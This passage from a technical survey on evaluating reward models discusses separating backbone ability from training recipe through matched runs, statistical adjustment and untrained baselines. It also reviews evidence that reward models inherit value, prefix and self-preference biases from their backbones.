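The lead over EditReward shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.5, so about a quarter of it came from the change of backbone. The remaining 4.5 points may not all come from the joint objective. Only the new model had GPT-5's critiques, and the teams may have differed in how much tuning they did, how many passes they made through the data, and how they ran the benchmark. The copied scores also don't include results from repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to chance.

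The same model can score differently under different test conditions. Yang, Long and colleagues also used their reward model to train the image editor OmniGen2. Before that training, the editor scored 6.28 on one benchmark in an earlier team's report and 6.42 when Yang, Long and colleagues ran it in their own environment. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list two RewardBench scores, 88.5 and 80.5, for another team's reward model on Gemma 2 2B. In a comparison with that model, the choice between these scores could affect the result more than a new training method would.

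The ranking-only model in the earlier table is a better baseline, because Yang, Long and colleagues trained it themselves with the same backbone, samples and code. It scored 79.2, which is 5.9 points below the joint model. They chose the language-loss weight from several values, but even the worst non-zero weight gave a gain of 4.0 points, so choosing the best weight can't explain the result.

A team that retrains its baselines loses the benefit if it then explains its results by comparison with a model trained elsewhere. *PaTaRM* (2025) includes scalar baselines trained the same way on Qwen3. The 8B baseline did worse on RewardBench than a Skywork model whose backbone the paper considers weaker, and the paper attributes this to the baseline's smaller training set. That may be right, but the two models also learned from different pairs. To test the explanation, the team would have to train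 the same backbone on more of the same data.

### Several backbones and several seeds

Even a perfectly matched experiment on one backbone shows only which recipe is better for that backbone. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, for example, adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data helped Qwen far more than Llama. The benefit of written reasoning may also depend on model size. *Think Twice* (2025) compares published models and finds that those trained to reason outperform scalar ones only above 14 billion parameters, though the models also differ in their data.

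The remedy is to repeat the comparison on several backbones, with several random seeds for each. Suppose that researchers test two recipes on $K$ backbones, with $R$ runs per recipe on each. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between repeated runs, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true difference between recipes from one backbone to another. The average difference then has a standard error of

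$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{KR}}.$$

The RewardBench 2 experiments give rough values for $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Repeated runs suggested a $\sigma$ of about 0.7 points. Adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data raised scores by between 3.4 and 9.6 points on the five backbones, which implies a $\tau$ of about 2 points after allowing for noise. With 24 training runs, a team could test each of two recipes 12 times on one backbone, for a standard error of 2.0 points, or three times on each of four backbones, for a standard error of 1.0. The single-backbone error is larger because extra seeds reduce only the contribution from $\sigma$, which is already small.

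The backbones should come from different families, because several checkpoints of one model are likely to respond similarly. Each recipe also needs the same number of tuning runs on each backbone. Reporting the difference for every backbone as well as the average is useful, because a recipe can gain two points on average and still do worse on one backbone.

Published work usually covers only part of this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on 12 backbones with their curated data, including five from the Gemma and Qwen2.5 families whose average scores ranged from 74.0 to 82.8. The data works across many backbones, but they didn't train the same backbones on a rival dataset. They compare two of the models with other teams' versions, though one of those versions seems, from its name, to use Qwen2 rather than Qwen2.5. Yang, Long and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over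 five inference seeds and repeated the training of the image editor three times, but they don't report repeating the training of the reward model.

The compute required is a reasonable excuse for a 70B model but a weaker one for small models. Yang, Long and colleagues needed 40 to 50 GPU-hours to train their 8B reward model, so 24 such runs would take about 1,000 to 1,200.

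## Subtracting the backbone's ability by statistics or by an untrained baseline

Matched training runs aren't always possible, because developers often withhold their data and most leaderboard readers can't afford to train a 70B model. Readers can still estimate the backbone's contribution to a published score and subtract it. They can predict that contribution from the backbone's scores on general benchmarks, or estimate it by testing the backbone as a judge before any reward training.

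### Predicting reward-model scores from general benchmarks

The 40-backbone experiment is a good test of such predictions because all its reward models were trained on the same data. Ahrabian and colleagues ran the backbones on 33 common benchmarks of coding, mathematics, safety, reading and other skills. Scores on several of these benchmarks correlated with the reward models' RewardBench scores at 0.8 or above. The correlation was strongest for ANLI, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a claim follows from it.

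A correlation of 0.8 means that the benchmark accounts for 64% of the variance in reward-model scores (0.8²), with a typical prediction error of 0.6 standard deviations (√(1 − 0.64)). For the reward models trained by regression, the standard deviation is 8.1 points, so the typical error is about 4.9 points. The ten best of these models lie within 7.1 points of each other, so the benchmark can't rank them reliably.

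Ahrabian and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared rankings. For each benchmark, they counted how many of its top $k$ backbones were also among the top $k$ for reward modelling. ANLI had the most overlap, but even that was fairly low near the top of the ranking, the part that matters most to someone choosing a backbone.

They then combined the benchmarks in an elastic net, a regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, often to zero. It kept five predictors: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), ToxiGen (recognising hateful text), IFEval (following precise instructions) and the number of parameters. The combination increased the overlap by 18% compared with the single most correlated benchmark, on average across the top 5 to top 10. The chosen predictors resemble RewardBench, which has many coding questions and a safety section, so the same weights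 may predict RewardBench 2 less well.

This ranking test was in-sample. The researchers chose the regression's settings by ten-fold cross-validation, but then fitted the final model to all the backbones and tested its ranking on the same ones. With about 35 candidate predictors and only 40 models, a regression will fit some noise. A single benchmark has no weights to fit, so the comparison favours the regression. A stricter test would hold out whole families, because eleven of the backbones are Qwen models and three are checkpoints of Tulu 3, so random folds would usually leave a model's close relatives in the training set.

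Adding estimates of each backbone's pretraining data cut the mean absolute error from 3.2% to 1.7%. (Predicting the average score for every model would give an error of about 6.5 points.) To make these estimates, the researchers sampled a million documents from five sources, including GitHub and Wikipedia, and calculated the average log-probability each backbone assigned to their tokens. A high average may mean the backbone was pretrained on similar text, but it also means the backbone is good at predicting text.

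That ability may explain the improvement by itself. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that how well a pretrained-only model predicts text also predicts how well it does on other tasks after fine-tuning. Overfitting could also explain the improvement. Ahrabian and colleagues could estimate the pretraining data for only some of the models, and the extra variables raised the number of predictors from five to ten. They don't say whether they measured either error on held-out models.

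### What the remainder contains

To adjust a leaderboard score, we subtract the score predicted for the backbone. In the notation used above, with $\hat b_i$ as the predicted contribution of backbone $i$, the remainder is

$$S_{ij}-\mu-\hat b_i \;=\; r_j + (b_i-\hat b_i) + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The recipe's contribution $r_j$ is only one of four terms, alongside the error in predicting the backbone's contribution, the interaction and the noise.

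The 40 backbones shared one recipe, so recipe differences can explain almost none of their average remainder of 3.2 points. A recipe tested on a single backbone would have to add clearly more than 3.2 points to stand out. Three of the four models built on Llama 3.1 8B in the RewardBench 2 table are within 1.1 points of each other, so this method couldn't separate them even if their recipes differed in quality.

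The adjustment also depends on which models the regression is fitted to. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to the reward-model score, and that teams with better backbones also have better recipes, which add another half point per point of ability. A regression across the leaderboard would have a slope of 1.5, and attributing all of it to the backbones would make the best-equipped teams' recipes look no better than average. Fitting the slope to models that share one recipe avoids this problem, but the only large set of such models stops at 10.3 billion parameters. Adjusting scores for Gemma 2 27B or Llama 3.1 70B means extrapolating far beyond that set's range of parameter counts, and parameter count is one of the predictors.

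The general benchmarks can be misleading too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 pretrained-only models by fitting

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level $r$, and $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. With compute held equal, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

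The researchers attribute most of this lead to "training on the test task". For example, some developers had started to put instruction data into pretraining, or had chosen their pretraining mix by its effect on benchmark scores. Unlike training on the test questions, this is legitimate, but it makes a benchmark score a poor measure of underlying ability. An adjustment based on GSM8K would predict too high a reward-model score for a backbone trained on such problems, and would therefore undervalue the recipe. If each GSM8K point raised the predicted reward-model score by 0.2, a 19-point advantage would lower the recipe's adjusted score by 3.8 points.

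### Reducing general ability to one number

Choosing a single benchmark as the control is somewhat arbitrary. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 benchmarks into one capabilities score to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They rescaled each benchmark's scores across models to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores along which the models differed most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 pretrained-only models.

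The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Two of the benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, which many reward models are also trained to predict. For chat models, the correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. By comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that these tests of alignment largely measure general capabilities.

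The same method could show which reward-model benchmarks mostly track the backbone's capabilities. A researcher would correlate reward-model scores on each benchmark with the backbones' capabilities scores, preferably using models trained with one recipe. The correlation would describe the benchmark, but it wouldn't give an adjusted score for any particular model. That still requires a regression and its residuals, with all the problems described above.

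The correlation also rises with the spread in ability among the models, and Ren and colleagues' chat models range widely, from Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. A correlation of 0.8 across such a set would fall to about 0.55 in a group with half the spread, even if the relationship and the size of the errors stayed the same. A weak correlation among the top 20 models on a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that backbone ability doesn't matter.

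### When adjustment removes real quality

A reward model that knows more physics is better at judging physics answers. Statistical adjustment for the backbone's ability removes credit for this knowledge, although that knowledge is part of what makes the reward model useful. Ren and colleagues point out a similar difficulty with safety, which they describe as intertwined with capability, partly because people prefer intelligent assistants.

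Suppose one reward model scores 90, exactly what its strong backbone predicts, and another scores 72 against a prediction of 66. Ranking these invented models by score minus prediction puts the second first, at +6 compared with 0, even though it makes 28 errors per 100 questions and the first makes 10. This ranking is suitable for comparing recipes but bad for choosing which model to use.

Adjusting for backbone ability can also remove part of the recipe's own contribution. Some recipes teach the backbone skills that general benchmarks measure, such as following a proof or noticing details in an image. The control scores should therefore come from the backbone as it was before reward training. A generative reward model can still answer ordinary questions, so the benchmarks could be run on the finished model instead, but the adjustment would then treat any ability the recipe added as backbone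 ability and subtract it.

Even then, the adjustment favours recipes that work on weak backbones. If a recipe works mainly by making good use of a knowledgeable backbone, much of its benefit will appear only on strong backbones, and a regression fitted across a leaderboard may attribute that benefit to the backbone.

### Testing the backbone before reward training

Researchers can measure the backbone's ability directly instead of predicting it. They can prompt the backbone to judge answers, use the probabilities it assigns to those answers, or train a small scoring layer on top of the frozen backbone.

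#### Prompted judges

Prompting is the simplest method, but it tends to understate what a backbone can contribute. A pretrained-only model may know enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one but fail to give a verdict in the requested form. Even a capable chat model's result depends on the instructions. In experiments by Frick and colleagues, changing the instructions moved Claude 3.5's accuracy by 9 points.

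*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) measured how unfamiliarity with the task affects scores on ordinary reasoning tests. In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math 7B beat the original model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel briefly trained the original and its fine-tuned versions with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage used one labelled question to teach the format. The second used the benchmark's questions without their answers and rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

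After this, the gap almost vanished, except that a DeepSeek model that had learned from a stronger teacher kept an advantage. Subtracting the original model's direct score would have credited fine-tuning with 27 points, most of which the original could gain with very little help. These weren't reward models, but a prompted backbone that has never judged answers has the same disadvantage.

The two-stage method, with one labelled comparison to teach the format, might also give a fairer baseline for judges. It would be risky on hard comparisons because there are only two possible verdicts, so a backbone that is right in 45% of its attempts at a question would learn to get it wrong every time.

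#### Rewards implied by probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can rank answers without asking the model to judge them. The simplest score is the answer's log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so this score favours short answers unless researchers correct for length. It also favours common phrasing, whether or not the answer is correct.

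If two checkpoints of the backbone are available, one from before post-training and one from after, their ratio gives a better-motivated score. Suppose that post-training maximised a reward $r$ while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The best possible result is the model

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

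where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. DPO relies on the same identity. For Llama 3.1 8B, we could score an answer by how much more probable it is under the Instruct version than under the pretrained-only one.

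This baseline needs no new training, but it assumes that post-training worked roughly as the formula describes. It also measures the preferences that the developer's post-training added, so it can miss knowledge that both checkpoints share.

#### A small layer on frozen weights

A linear probe trains only a scoring layer and keeps the backbone's weights fixed. Its accuracy shows how much of the information needed for judging can be read from the backbone's hidden states with a single weighted sum. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* compares probes with log-probability judges on VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs of answers about images. The probes learned to score real image captions above edited copies, in which "red fence" might become "blue fence".

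| Backbone | Log-probability judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | not listed | 72.4 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 57.0 | 60.2 |

The two baselines rank the backbones differently. GLM has the highest score of the four as a log-probability judge and the lowest as a probe. Among the Qwen models, the 2B backbone is the best log-probability judge. With probes, the 32B model is clearly ahead, and the three smaller ones are too close to rank because each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

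A probe's score also depends on which layer it reads. Scalar reward models normally use the last layer, but the best layer for these probes was 4 to 12 layers below it. For the 4B backbone, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the five most informative categories of another test, Multimodal RewardBench. A researcher who put the baseline probe on the last layer would wrongly credit those 5.8 points to reward training.

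The choice of training data for the probe can change the sign of the result. After full reward training on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public preference collection, the 2B backbone scored 72.7 on the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V. The next table subtracts three baselines from this score.

| Baseline for the 2B backbone | Baseline score | Apparent gain from reward training |
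|---|---|---|
| Log-probability judge (all 1,247 pairs) | 56.9 | 15.8 |
| Probe trained on the same RLAIF-V pairs | 67.2 | 5.5 |
| Probe trained on edited captions | 74.7 | −2.0 |

The second row is the most useful for studying a recipe, because the frozen and fully trained models learned from the same pairs. Its 5.5 points estimate the gain from letting training change the backbone's weights. The third row shows that the backbone already contained information that the probe trained on RLAIF-V failed to use. It doesn't show that reward training did damage. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the fully trained model beats the caption probe by 61.3 to 57.4.

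Any baseline of this kind can underestimate the backbone's ability. In the comparison described earlier, even the 32B probe did worse than the same backbone used as a generative judge. A paper that reports a gain over an untrained backbone should therefore describe the baseline in as much detail as the new model, including the instructions if the baseline is prompted, or the layer and data if it is a probe.

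### Giving every backbone the same training

If unfamiliarity with the task distorts the comparison, researchers can train every model on the task before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 of their models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. This reduced the newer models' leads from 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K to half a point on each. To check the method, they first trained only some of the older models on the task, which gave those models leads of 9 and 22 points over the others. Training all the models on the task then reduced both leads to 0.6 points.

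Zhang and colleagues extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, with a separate fine-tuning run for every combination. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. After training, a single component explained 86% of the variance in scores. The researchers describe the result as a measure of a model's potential, and recommend direct testing to find out how a model performs as released.

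Training different backbones on the same preference data applies the same idea to reward models. The HelpSteer2 scores from the 40-backbone experiment can therefore serve as trained baselines for other teams' models. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2 with the HelpSteer2 regression recipe and 93.1 with the first Skywork recipe on cleaned data. This comparison shows a 9.9-point advantage for the Skywork recipe as a whole on that benchmark, without requiring a regression on general benchmarks.

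The weakness of a trained baseline is that it depends on the training data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16%. Reward modelling has the same problem. In the RewardBench 2 grid, adding the Skywork data to the Tulu data shifted the gap between Llama and Qwen by 6.2 points. Changing the reference data in the same way would shift an adjusted comparison of two recipes, one on each backbone, by the same amount. Using several reference datasets would at least show how much the comparison changes.

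### Points gained and errors removed

Even with a baseline, the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. Suppose one recipe raises accuracy from 70 to 80, and another, on a stronger backbone, raises it from 90 to 93.

| Measure | 70 to 80 | 90 to 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 3 |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 30% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Share of removable errors removed, if 5% of labels are wrong | 40% | 60% |

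The two recipes remove nearly equal shares of the errors, 10 of 30 for the first and 3 of 10 for the second, although the first gains more than three times as many points. The share of errors removed, $(S-B)/(100-B)$ for a final score $S$ and a baseline $B$, is usually fairer than the point gain when backbones differ, because a model that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points. It also stays the same if we rescale the scores so that chance counts as zero.

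This measure becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where small changes in the denominator matter. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95. The second recipe has then removed 3 of the 5 removable errors and comes out well ahead. Wrong labels are probably not a serious problem for RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues had people recheck 50 of the questions that their ten best models most often got wrong, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label 98% of the time. On older preference test sets, which have ceilings of 60 to 70%, the measure would be nearly meaningless if it ignored the ceiling.

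An error in the baseline also affects both measures. If the trained model scores 80 and the prompted backbone scores 68, training gains 12 points and removes 38% of the errors. If worse instructions lower the baseline to 59, the same model appears to gain 21 points and remove 51% of the errors. Ranking recipes by gain therefore rewards teams that put little effort into their baselines. Both models' raw scores should appear next to any gain, so that readers can judge whether the baseline was reasonable and calculate the measure they need.

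## Tests of the preferences a reward model inherits from its backbone

Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can still reward different answers. Accuracy benchmarks use questions with right and wrong answers, but many requests have several acceptable answers, and a policy trained on a reward model's scores will move towards the one the reward model ranks highest. The ties domain of RewardBench 2 covers part of this gap, but two models can get the same score there even if they rank equally correct answers in opposite orders.

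### One-word answers to questions about value

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3) as a complete answer, rather than sampling answers. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" for the one built on Gemma 2 2B and "freedom" for the one built on Llama 3.2 3B.

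Largely the same team measured this difference more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a dictionary of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2, with 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in slightly different wordings. The team scored only words from their lists with these prompts, because each word requires a separate run of the reward model. They also analysed full-vocabulary scores for two prompts.

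Because reward models use different scales, the team compared the median rank of each group of words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40 to 0.43. Two normal distributions with equal spread overlap a lot at that effect size, and a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

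The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models, since their top ten also had more communion words than agency words.

The prompts about the worst thing help rule out the possibility that Gemma-based models simply score words like "love" higher whatever the question. Christian and colleagues had found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores, possibly because the backbone was trained to predict text. If that explained the preference, Gemma-based models would also favour these words as answers about the worst thing, but the pattern reversed. The evidence is weaker for a second word list, which covers five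 moral values. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of prompt, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority, so those differences may have little to do with values. Only the words about care showed a clear reversal.

Comparing the ten published models can't isolate the backbone's effect, because backbone and model size are confounded. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. In the 2025 study, the backbone alone explained 27% of the variance in how similar the models' token rankings were. When Christian and colleagues added the models' RewardBench ranks to the regression, the backbone's coefficient was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank. This doesn't establish that the backbone has little effect, because the three large Gemma-based models ranked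 second, third and fifth, so models with similar ranks often shared a backbone.

### The same difference before reward training

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in their backbones. The team calculated the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same difference, including the reversal when the prompt asks for the worst thing. The pretrained-only versions did too, so the difference existed before either developer's post-training.

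The team also compared the backbones across their whole shared vocabulary by treating the log-ratio of their probabilities as a reward, in effect the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. A plain log-ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

$$\text{score}(y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a score of only about 0.000003. One that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log-ratio of 1.6 and a score of 0.48. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience". The measure then put all ten at the top of its ranking.

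In the comparison of the two small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens they share, and "Love" scored second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, which the paper takes as a sign that the difference strengthens. But the weighting also makes the gap grow when a model becomes more certain of one answer. In the comparison with Gemma 2 27B, "Love" scores −0.64 and no other token scores below −0.001, which suggests that this model answers "Love" almost every time. Larger models may therefore have much the same preference as smaller ones, but with more certainty.

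### How much reward training changes

The team built their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings, to separate the effect of the backbone from that of the training recipe. They trained one pair of models on the second release of the Skywork data, which has about 77,000 comparisons. They trained others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

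During the Skywork run, the team saved the models every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary with each checkpoint. The gap between the two backbones was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and then levelled off with more than half of the 9,578 steps left. The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

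The final gap depended more on the amount of data than on its source. The team estimates that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes at least about 100,000 comparisons. That may not be enough for other backbones. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from Llama persisted at 106,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, that difference seemed to widen slightly.

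Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after being trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The team's training method keeps the backbone's word-prediction layer and penalises changes that damage the backbone's ability to write. This may also preserve the backbone's preferences.

These experiments are much better evidence than the ten published models, but they are small. The checkpoint results come from one prompt, and the training used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Training that updates every weight might remove more of the backbone's preferences.

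### When different backbones converge

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of bias and found that preference data can largely override the backbone. They added short openings such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to answers and measured how the reward model's choices changed. They trained reward models on seven backbones, from OPT with 350 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion, using Reddit comments ranked by votes. They also trained on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies.

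A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit compared copies of the same answer with different openings. It chose the copy that began "I am a woman." over the copy with no added opening 98.8% of the time, and over the copy that began "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse of two different answers cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

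To see where the bias came from, Kumar and colleagues also prompted the original backbones to choose between the answers. Each backbone had its own preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon 7B preferred the reverse. The reward models trained on the Reddit data all tended to favour "woman" among the gender openings and, less strongly, "black" among the racial ones. Those trained on Anthropic's data preferred answers without a gender opening. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data.

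The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Agency and communion | Prefix bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward model scores | Single words | Pairs of full answers with short openings |
| Backbones trained | Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B | Seven older models |
| Preference data | 13,000 to 106,000 general comparisons | Reddit sets of around 10,000 comparisons, and Anthropic's data |
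| Test of the backbone | Probability of each word | Prompted choice between two answers |
| Main evidence | Size of the gap between backbones | Direction of each preference |

The last row explains part of the apparent conflict. Reward models can favor the same opening to different degrees. After training on the legal advice data, the average deviation from an even choice between gender openings ranged from 0.36 for Falcon 7B to 0.48 for Flan-T5-Large, out of a maximum of 0.50. Models also converged in the word test, where the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank during training.

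The prefix study's test of the original backbones is a weak point, because some of the initial variety could come from their unfamiliarity with judging. The study measures the backbones with a prompted test and the reward models with a trained score, so convergence between them is harder to interpret than a change measured the same way throughout.

The prefix preferences probably converged more fully because the Reddit labels were more relevant to the test. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since the Reddit sets were smaller than most of the sets in the word experiments. On the Reddit data, answers with any of the openings generally beat answers with none, perhaps because readers vote for comments that sound personal. General preference data rarely bears on whether love is better than freedom, so training may leave those scores close to what they would be from the backbone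 alone. Both studies can therefore be right about the source of the bias they measured. Running both tests on the same trained models would test this explanation.

Results for two other traits support the idea that the answer depends on the trait. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent reward models, including two that share the Skywork-V2 recipe and two built on Llama 3.1 8B. One test measured how often a model switched to a wrong answer suggested by the user on questions it could answer correctly. The other measured the correlation between the confidence expressed in the answer a model preferred and whether the model had got the question right.

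| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| RM-RB2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

Changing the recipe on Llama shifts agreement with the user by 27 points, while changing the backbone within the Skywork recipe shifts it by 7. For confidence, the backbone makes the larger difference, 0.17 compared with 0.08 for the recipe. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results show why findings about one bias can't be assumed to apply to all biases.

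### From single words to full-length answers

One-word answers give limited evidence about how a reward model will judge ordinary replies. Reward models learn mostly from answers of several sentences or more, so a single word is unlike almost all of their training data. A long answer's score also depends on its accuracy, structure and tone, so a small preference for words about freedom could have no noticeable effect on it. The word test is better at detecting a difference between backbones than at predicting its practical effect.

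Some evidence suggests that the results extend beyond single tokens. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens. But a search for extreme scores can turn up strings that no policy would write. A more direct test would compare reward models trained with the same recipe on different backbones, using pairs of full-length answers of equal quality. One pair might be two replies to someone considering a job abroad, one emphasising independence and the other family.

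Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text generated by their own backbone. They collected answers to 977 chat prompts from eight language models and had each reward model rank the eight answers to every prompt. They then averaged the ranks for each language model's answers and compared reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

Qwen's answers could rank high because they are better, so the test for bias is whether Qwen-based reward models rank them higher than other reward models do. All the reward models ranked the same eight models' answers, so the answers' overall quality can't explain such a difference. The researchers found that all three groups of reward models favored their own backbone's answers, and describe the preference as slight but statistically significant. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based ones did, even though both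 descend from the same pretrained model, so post-training must also contribute to the preference.

The preference remained when the researchers analysed reward models trained on Tulu data separately from those trained on Skywork data. Reward models trained on the Tulu data, which includes some of Tulu's own answers, also favoured Tulu's answers more. Both the backbone and the recipe therefore shape this preference.

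The ranks don't show whether the reward models respond to style or content. For example, a reward model may share its backbone's factual errors and so give high scores to answers that contain them.

Fein and colleagues tested style more directly, using 4,800 full-length answers. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, which accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks. Correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4. The averages were similar for Skywork-V2 on Llama (0.11) and on Qwen3 8B (0.09), and Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up these preferences from the preference data. However, an answer typical of a capable model may simply be better, and a correlation within one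 reward model can't rule that out.

Results for prompted judges are more mixed, and not every model favours itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed no clear preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. According to the literature review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), one study found that judges favour text they find probable, whoever wrote it. That could explain many cases of self-preference, because a model usually finds its own text probable.

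### Benchmarks with answers from few models

Self-preference can distort a benchmark if a few models wrote most of the answers. Suppose a reward model picks the right answer in 70% of pairs, and the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is normally distributed. A preference for its backbone's answers equal to a tenth of the gap's standard deviation would raise accuracy to 73% if the backbone wrote all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and lower it to 66% if the reverse were true. If the backbone wrote the right answer in half the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half, accuracy would stay at about 70%.

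Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by taking answers from many models, as Malik and colleagues did with 20 across RewardBench 2. They can also take the right and wrong answers to each question from the same model, so that any preference for its style applies to both. The precise instruction following questions in RewardBench 2 do this, mainly to keep the quality of the answers equal. PPE's correctness tests and most pairs in RM-Bench also do it. A benchmark built this way can use a single model without giving related reward models much of an advantage, as long as that model's right and wrong answers don't differ noticeably in style.

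While building the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared questions whose four answers came from one model with questions whose answers came from a random mix of nine models. Reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so mixing answers from different models probably did little to favour particular backbones. The effect could be larger in a benchmark that uses only two or three models.

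## Tests of reward models in use: selecting answers and training policies

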